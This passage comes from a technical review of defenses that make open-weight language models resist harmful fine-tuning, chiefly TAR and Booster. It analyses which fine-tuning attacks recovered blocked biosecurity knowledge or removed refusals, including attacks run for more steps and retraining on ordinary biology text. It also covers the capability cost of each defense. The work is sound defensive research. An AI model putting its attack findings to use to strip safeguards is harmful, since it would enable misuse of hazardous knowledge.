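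They also trained their own TAR models with the default settings. TAR lowered the average score after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. Booster's average stayed within 0.04 of the undefended score on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B.

Because several defenses were designed for weaker attackers, Hossain and colleagues added a test that allowed attackers at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. They tuned Booster and a version of TAR against the best attack within these limits, then searched for new attacks on the tuned models, both within the limits and at full strength.

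| Defense and model | Weakened attack, before | Weakened attack, with tuned defense |
|---|---|---|
| Booster, Qwen3-8B | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Booster, Llama-3-8B | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| TAR, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.39 | 0.22 |

Against the full-strength attack, every configuration of both defenses scored at least 0.82. A defended model that withstood a small attack could therefore still fail completely against a larger one.

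TamperBench measures whether a model refuses harmful requests, not whether it has lost hazardous knowledge, so these results provide little evidence about TAR's entropy objective. PATCHER's comparison with TAR has the same limitation because it used the refusal version of TAR. Of these studies, the one by Qi and colleagues is the most relevant to the plateau that entropy training produces.

### A higher cost, or a match with the training attacks

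A plateau could mean that the defense makes every attack more expensive. It could also mean that the defense works only against attacks that resemble those the defender simulated. To separate the two, it helps to define the attacker's cost as

C(θ) = min over a of c(a) / p(a)

where a is a complete choice of attack settings, c(a) is the compute needed for one run, and p(a) is the probability that a run produces a model that is both harmful and capable. A plateau shows that p(a) is low for the settings tested. It sets no lower limit on C, because other settings may work better. A successful attack, by contrast, does set an upper limit.

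For the TAR biosecurity model, that limit was about 1,000 steps in the successful attacks. In the test by Tamirisa and colleagues, an unlearning method without simulated attacks failed in fewer than 20 steps. TAR may therefore have raised the number of steps an attacker needs by a factor of up to about 50. But that won't stop an attacker who can run 1,000 steps, and the word "unrecoverable" doesn't fit a model whose blocked knowledge came back in every run of one configuration.

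Qi and colleagues got very different results from attacks of the same size on TAR. If the compute needed for a successful attack were inherent in the model, those attacks should have had roughly equal success, whatever the seed, software or settings. The recovery after training on supposedly harmless data is also evidence that attackers don't have to supply the missing knowledge themselves. Both observations suggest that much of the measured plateau depended on the attack settings.

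Booster on Qwen3 provides the best evidence that a defense can make harmful fine-tuning harder. Its harmfulness stayed at 0.07 even when Hossain and colleagues searched for new attacks on the tuned model, so the result doesn't depend on a single favorable configuration. The added difficulty was small, however, because the defense held only against attackers limited to 64 steps and 2% harmful data.

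Even modest protection can be worth having if the developer describes it accurately. Qi and colleagues compare this to a rating for safes that certifies a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A developer rating a language model this way would have to report the number of steps, the kinds of fine-tuning and the amount of searching that the defense withstood, and give the worst result instead of the average.

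The strongest remaining argument for TAR's plateau is that it became higher and longer as the simulated attacks increased from 8 to 64 steps. This could mean that defenders can gain lasting resistance by using more compute, or only that they can prepare for more steps of one particular kind of attack. Repeating the comparison with attack settings that the defender never simulated would distinguish the two. If the longer simulations also increased the effort required for the easiest successful attack that a broad search could find, the plateau would reflect a real barrier. If the benefit disappeared, the longer training would only have fitted the defense more closely to the simulated attacks.

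## Balancing resistance against benign capability

It is easy to make a model resist fine-tuning if it doesn't have to be useful. A model with random weights has no hazardous knowledge for an attacker to recover. A model that refuses every request may well keep refusing after an attack, and one that writes "error" in response to every prompt is already in the state that CTRAP is designed to produce. Henderson and colleagues therefore gave MLAC a second loss to keep the training from wiping out the whole network. Most later methods include a similar loss, called the retain loss.

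### What the retain loss has to outweigh

The weight on the tamper-resistance loss determines how much the benign loss can rise in exchange for more resistance. Suppose the defender maximizes entropy with weight λ_TR and gives cross-entropy on benign text a weight of 1. A change to the model then lowers the total loss whenever it raises the benign loss by less than λ_TR nats for each nat of entropy it adds.

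For example, suppose Llama 3 has a loss of 2 nats on benign text, and an attacked but undefended copy has an entropy of 2 nats on harmful text. The table compares that model with two others, and the defender wants the one with the lowest total.

| Model | Entropy on harmful text after attack | Loss on benign text | Total with λ_TR = 1 | Total with λ_TR = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 2 | 2 | 0 | −6 |
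| Uniform output on all text | 11.76 | 11.76 | 0 | −35.3 |
| Uniform output on harmful text only | 11.76 | 2 | −9.8 | −45.0 |

The selective model has the lowest total at either weight, but training may not find it. A ruined model scores no better than an undefended one at a weight of 1 but far better at a weight of 4, so at the higher weight training can lower the total a lot by damaging the model indiscriminately.

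A limit on the tamper-resistance loss also limits how much benign performance is worth sacrificing for it, whereas unclamped cross-entropy sets no such limit. In MLAC, calibration caps the harmful loss at about 0.69 nats and both losses have a weight of 1, so the defender never gains by raising the desired-task loss by more than 0.69 nats.

### One desired task in MLAC

MLAC's retain loss is the cross-entropy on profession classification, computed on the unattacked model. It protects only what the feature extractor needs for that task and leaves everything else the pretrained model learned unprotected.

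This suits a model with one known purpose, but people download large pretrained models for purposes that the developer didn't foresee. Henderson and colleagues call for tests on many desired tasks. They also distinguish a model that makes good predictions from one that adapts well to new tasks, and leave the second goal to future work. A defender could pursue it directly by simulating benign fine-tuning as well and adding the loss that results:

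L_adapt(θ) = L_benign( finetune(θ; D_benign) )

This is the standard meta-learning objective, with the benign task in place of the harmful one. It would require a second inner loop in every round.

### Alternating updates in SOPHON

Deng and colleagues first write the problem with a fixed budget for damage. The defender maximizes the attacked model's loss on the restricted task, subject to

average over benign x of max{ 0, L(θ; x) − L(θ₀; x) } < ε

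where θ₀ are the original weights and ε is the tolerated damage. The maximum with zero means that an improvement on one example can't make up for a loss on another. A budget is also easier to interpret than a weight, because the developer can state in advance how much benign performance the defense may cost.

The constrained problem is hard to solve, so they replace it with a weighted sum, which they approximate by alternating between two kinds of update.

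1. The defender simulates fine-tuning on the restricted task and updates the weights with the suppression loss, at learning rate α.
2. The defender trains the model on its original task with an ordinary loss, at learning rate β.

By default, SOPHON makes one suppression update and one retain update per cycle for 800 cycles, with step sizes of α = 0.0003 and β = 0.0005 respectively. It doesn't explicitly weight the two losses. With plain gradient descent and small steps, each cycle would approximate a step on a weighted sum in which the retain loss counts β/α, or about 1.7 times, as much as the suppression loss. But SOPHON uses Adam, which rescales each update by the recent size of the gradients. If the two kinds of update keep separate statistics, multiplying one loss by ten barely changes the balance, so a defender can switch to a loss with a different scale without finding a new weight.

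Alternation has drawbacks too. Alternating updates can undo each other, whereas in a weighted sum, conflicting gradients partly cancel before the weights change. Each cycle also ends with ordinary training, so the defender releases the model right after an update that doesn't optimize for resistance.

SOPHON's retain loss covers only the original task. Accuracy on its ten image classes dropped by 3.4 points, which means about nine times as many errors. The largest network, with 53.9 million parameters, ended at 96.2% accuracy, and the smallest, with 9.6 million, at 91.2%. Deng and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more room to meet both goals, but the networks also differ in design, so size may not explain the whole gap. The main reason to download a pretrained model is to adapt it to a new task, and accuracy on the original classes doesn't measure how well the protected model adapts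 to permitted ones.

### Outputs and hidden states in TAR

TAR's retain loss has two terms:

L_retain(θ) = average over x in D_retain of [ L_LM(θ; x) + ‖h_θ(x) − h_ref(x)‖² ]

L_LM is the cross-entropy on benign text. It preserves the probability of the correct next token, but not how the model distributes the remaining probability or computes its prediction. The second term compares the model's hidden states h_θ with those of a reference model, h_ref. It constrains thousands of numbers per token instead of one probability, so it keeps the model's internal processing of benign text close to the reference model's.

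The hidden-state term still lets the defender build resistance through weight changes that barely alter the hidden states. For a small change Δ in the weights, the hidden states change by about JΔ, where J is the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the weights. If the model starts at the reference, the penalty is therefore about ‖JΔ‖², which is zero when JΔ = 0. The defender probably has fewer such changes to use when the harmful and benign texts are similar, because a change that disrupts the processing of hazardous biology is likely to affect ordinary biology as well.

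The paper is inconsistent about the reference model. Its equation uses the model after the initial safeguard, Random Mapping, while its pseudocode uses the original model. Random Mapping already damages general ability, so matching the safeguarded model's hidden states would preserve some of that damage, while matching the original's would help repair it.

Neither term constrains the model on text unlike the retain data. Tamirisa and colleagues used the same kind of retain data for all three blocked subjects, a mixture of ordinary biology passages and general instructions. When the blocked subject is chemical security, the terms protect ordinary chemistry only to the extent that the instruction data covers it or the model processes it similarly to the retain data.

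### The price of a higher weight

Tamirisa and colleagues trained biosecurity models with λ_TR set to 1 and to 4, keeping the weight on the retain loss at 1. The table's last column gives the general accuracy lost per point of post-attack accuracy removed, compared with the row above.

| Model | Accuracy on retained subjects | Biosecurity accuracy after attack | Points lost per point removed |
|---|---|---|---|
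| No defense | 67.3% | 70.5% | |
| TAR, λ_TR = 1 | 62.5% | 39.9% | 0.16 |
| TAR, λ_TR = 4 | 54.7% | 35.2% | 1.66 |

At a weight of 1, TAR lowered post-attack accuracy by 30.6 points and general accuracy by 4.8. Raising the weight to 4 lowered post-attack accuracy by only another 4.7 points and general accuracy by another 7.8. With this increase, general accuracy fell about ten times as much per point of added protection as it had at a weight of 1.

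The paper's text describes the gain from the higher weight as nearly 10%, about twice the 4.7 points in its table. The larger figure appears to be left over from the first version of the paper, in which post-attack accuracy fell from 40.8% to 31.3%. In that version, the higher weight lowered general accuracy by 0.8 points for each point of protection gained. In the later results, it gains about half as much protection for each point of general accuracy lost.

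Protection becomes harder to gain as the attacked model's accuracy approaches the 25% expected by chance. At a weight of 1, the attacked model scored 14.9 points above chance. The higher weight cut that margin by almost a third, but it also cut the model's above-chance general accuracy by about a fifth.

Whether the higher weight is worth the loss in benign capability depends on which attacks it stops. If it only improves resistance to attacks that already worked poorly, every legitimate user gets a less capable model, while attackers who use parameter-efficient fine-tuning are unaffected. The averages don't show which attacks it stops, and two weights are too few to find the best setting.

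### Why weights don't carry over between objectives

TAR gives its resistance loss a weight of 4.0 when blocking biosecurity knowledge by maximizing entropy, and 0.1 when preserving refusals with DPO. The two losses have different scales, so a weight 40 times as large doesn't mean that resistance counts 40 times as much.

Entropy ranges from 0 to 11.76 nats, so at a weight of 4 it can change the total loss by up to 47. The DPO loss is 0.69 when the attacked model's margin is zero and can fall only to zero from there. At a weight of 0.1, that improvement is worth about 0.07. (A simulated attack can make the margin negative, in which case the loss starts higher.)

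The gradients also scale differently. TAR averages entropy over token positions, so longer passages don't systematically produce a larger loss. The DPO margin sums log-probabilities over the whole answer, so it tends to grow with the answer's length. The DPO gradient also depends on β, the constant that multiplies the margin. When the margin is zero, the derivative of the loss with respect to the margin is −β/2, so doubling β has the same effect on the gradient as doubling λ_TR.

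A defender therefore has to choose a new weight for each objective. PATCHER's version of TAR, which applied a 40-fold higher weight of 4.0 to DPO, is an example of what can otherwise go wrong. A fair comparison would train models with each objective at several weights, then compare the resistance of those with equal general accuracy.

Sometimes one method is better on both resistance and benign capability, so the choice doesn't depend on how much weight each gets. TAR with a weight of 1 kept 13 percentage points more general accuracy than MLAC-AR and had lower post-attack accuracy in biosecurity (39.9% versus 50.6%), though the two methods differ in more than their outer-loop objectives.

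### What each part of TAR costs

In the first version of their paper, Tamirisa and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time. The table gives the results for biosecurity.

| Model | Retained subjects | Biosecurity, before attack | Biosecurity, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| Full TAR | 54.9% | 24.0% | 31.3% |
| Without simulated attacks | 59.7% | 27.3% | 59.4% |
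| Without the initial safeguard | 62.5% | 47.3% | 46.9% |
| Without the hidden-state term | 49.6% | 26.6% | 38.7% |

Adding the simulated attacks to the initial safeguard lowered post-attack accuracy by 28.1 points, which was worth the 4.8-point loss in general accuracy.

Random Mapping, the initial safeguard, lowered general accuracy by 7.6 points on its own, well over half of TAR's total loss of 12.4. In this version, it also improved resistance, lowering TAR's post-attack accuracy by 15.6 points. In the later version, leaving it out made little difference to post-attack accuracy, which makes the loss of general accuracy harder to justify. RMU, an unlearning method that also scrambles the hidden states of hazardous text, kept 65.8% general accuracy and lowered biosecurity accuracy to 31.2% before any attack. Starting TAR from a gentler safeguard like RMU might preserve several points of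 general accuracy, though the experiments didn't include that combination.

The retain loss can also recover some of the general accuracy lost in the initial Random Mapping step. With λ_TR = 1, the finished TAR model had higher general accuracy than Random Mapping alone (62.5% versus 59.7%), even after 750 rounds of simulated attacks.

The hidden-state term improved both capability and resistance: removing it lowered general accuracy by 5.3 points and raised post-attack accuracy by 7.4. Resistance and capability therefore don't always trade off, and a defender who can improve the retain loss may not have to accept weaker protection. However, this result comes from a single comparison, and it is unclear why the term helped resistance.

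### Capability before any attack

Most users will experience a defense's drawbacks in the model as released. In the current version of the TAR paper, the defense lowered accuracy on the retained subjects by 12.6 percentage points when the blocked subject was biosecurity, 11.7 for chemical security and 7.5 for cybersecurity, an average of 10.6. Random guessing gives 25% accuracy, so these losses are about 30%, 27% and 17% of the undefended model's above-chance accuracy. Tamirisa and colleagues describe the trade-off as modest and compare it to the accuracy image classifiers lose when made robust to manipulated inputs.

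The true loss of benign capability could be larger, because the measure leaves out the MMLU subjects closest to the blocked one. If a model lost much of its ordinary biology knowledge along with the hazardous kind, its retained accuracy would show little of that loss. Multiple-choice questions also don't test whether a model can write or follow long instructions. Qi and colleagues warn that evaluations can easily miss important side effects of a safeguard, and that accounting for all of them takes a lot of work.

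Losing capability also weakens the case for the defense. Henderson and colleagues point out that restricting access to one model achieves little if an equally capable one is freely available, since malicious users can use that one instead. Similarly, as a resistant model loses general ability, more undefended models can match it, which gives both malicious and legitimate users a reason to switch.

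### Capability after benign fine-tuning

A released model may perform well and still adapt poorly. TAR's retain loss doesn't address this, because it scores only the unattacked weights.

The economics test by Tamirisa and colleagues is the main evidence on adaptation. After 800 steps of fine-tuning, one of the two TAR models improved from 59.7% to 64.7% accuracy on high-school economics questions.

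This is good evidence that TAR models can still learn, but the learning rate was only a tenth of the one used in many of the test attacks. The results also don't include an undefended model given the same fine-tuning, so they don't show whether TAR slowed the learning. Some of the improvement may be recovery of economics knowledge that the defense had suppressed. The first version's figures are compatible with this, since the biosecurity model started lower, at 56.7%, but ended at almost the same level, 64.2%.

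A biologist with no harmful intent could remove the safeguard by accident. When Qi and colleagues trained a TAR model on ordinary biology text, the model regained much of the blocked knowledge.

### Capability after a harmful attack

TAR models also lose general ability when they resist an attack, and an independent test suggests that the damage is severe. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, fine-tuned eleven models for 500 steps and tested them every 100 steps. At each step t, they computed

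score(t) = safety(t) · capability(t)

where safety is the error rate on WMDP biosecurity questions and capability is the average accuracy on three general tests. They then combined the scores over the whole attack into one number.

TAR scored high on safety over the attack, at 0.917, but only 0.144 on capability. Its combined score of 0.145 was the lowest of the eleven (the paper's text gives 0.161). An undefended Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.316.

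Both of TAR's component figures are suspicious. Random guessing on four-choice questions would give a safety score of 0.75, but TAR's score of 0.917 means the model answered only about 8% of the biosecurity questions correctly. Its capability score was also below what guessing should achieve on most of the questions. The attacked model probably often produced no answer that the scoring software could read. In that case, the test shows that the model had stopped working as an assistant, but not how much knowledge it had lost.

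The combined score also penalizes a defense if the attacked model becomes useless, although Tamirisa and colleagues consider that the attacker's problem. TAR's low score is therefore not evidence that it is easier to misuse than the other ten models.

Losing benign capability during fine-tuning is more worrying for a legitimate developer whose data contains some of the blocked material. Some of TAR's simulated attacks resemble this situation because they switch from benign to harmful text, on average about two-thirds of the way through. But after these attacks, TAR measures only the model's entropy on harmful text, not its competence on benign text.

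A defender could add a retain loss at the attacked weights, as Kang, Park and Ahn did for ordinary pictures. For a language model, this would protect developers whose data is contaminated, but it would also leave attackers with a more capable model. If Yi and colleagues are right that general ability is what lets a model relearn blocked material quickly, protecting that ability would weaken the defense. The disagreement is therefore about whether a defender can keep a model competent without also helping it relearn the blocked material quickly.

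### Hazardous text in the retain data

The retain loss preserves the model's ability to predict whatever text is in the retain data, even if that text is hazardous. For the first public TAR model, hazardous text had contaminated the instruction data in the retain set. On that text, the retain loss trained the model to predict the next token, while the tamper-resistance loss trained it to be uncertain about that token.

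The retain data included instructions with answers, while the tamper-resistance loss used passages of text. This difference may explain why the knowledge remained available in one question format but not in the standard one. Cleaning the data and retraining fixed the weakness, so the data caused it rather than the entropy objective.

Even careful sorting will probably leave some passages in the wrong set. Tamirisa and colleagues had a language model label each biology passage as cellular biology or not, which is a different distinction from hazardous or harmless. Of the 49,984 passages, 7,558 went into the forget set and 42,426 into the retain set. The retain set is so much larger that if 1% of its passages belonged in the forget set, those roughly 424 passages would equal nearly 6% of the forget set.

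A stricter filter would reduce these errors, but it would also discard harmless passages that resemble hazardous ones. Those passages protect the model's ordinary biology capability from the tamper-resistance loss. Removing them would make the model less useful to biologists and medical users, and the retained-subject score would hardly reflect the decline.
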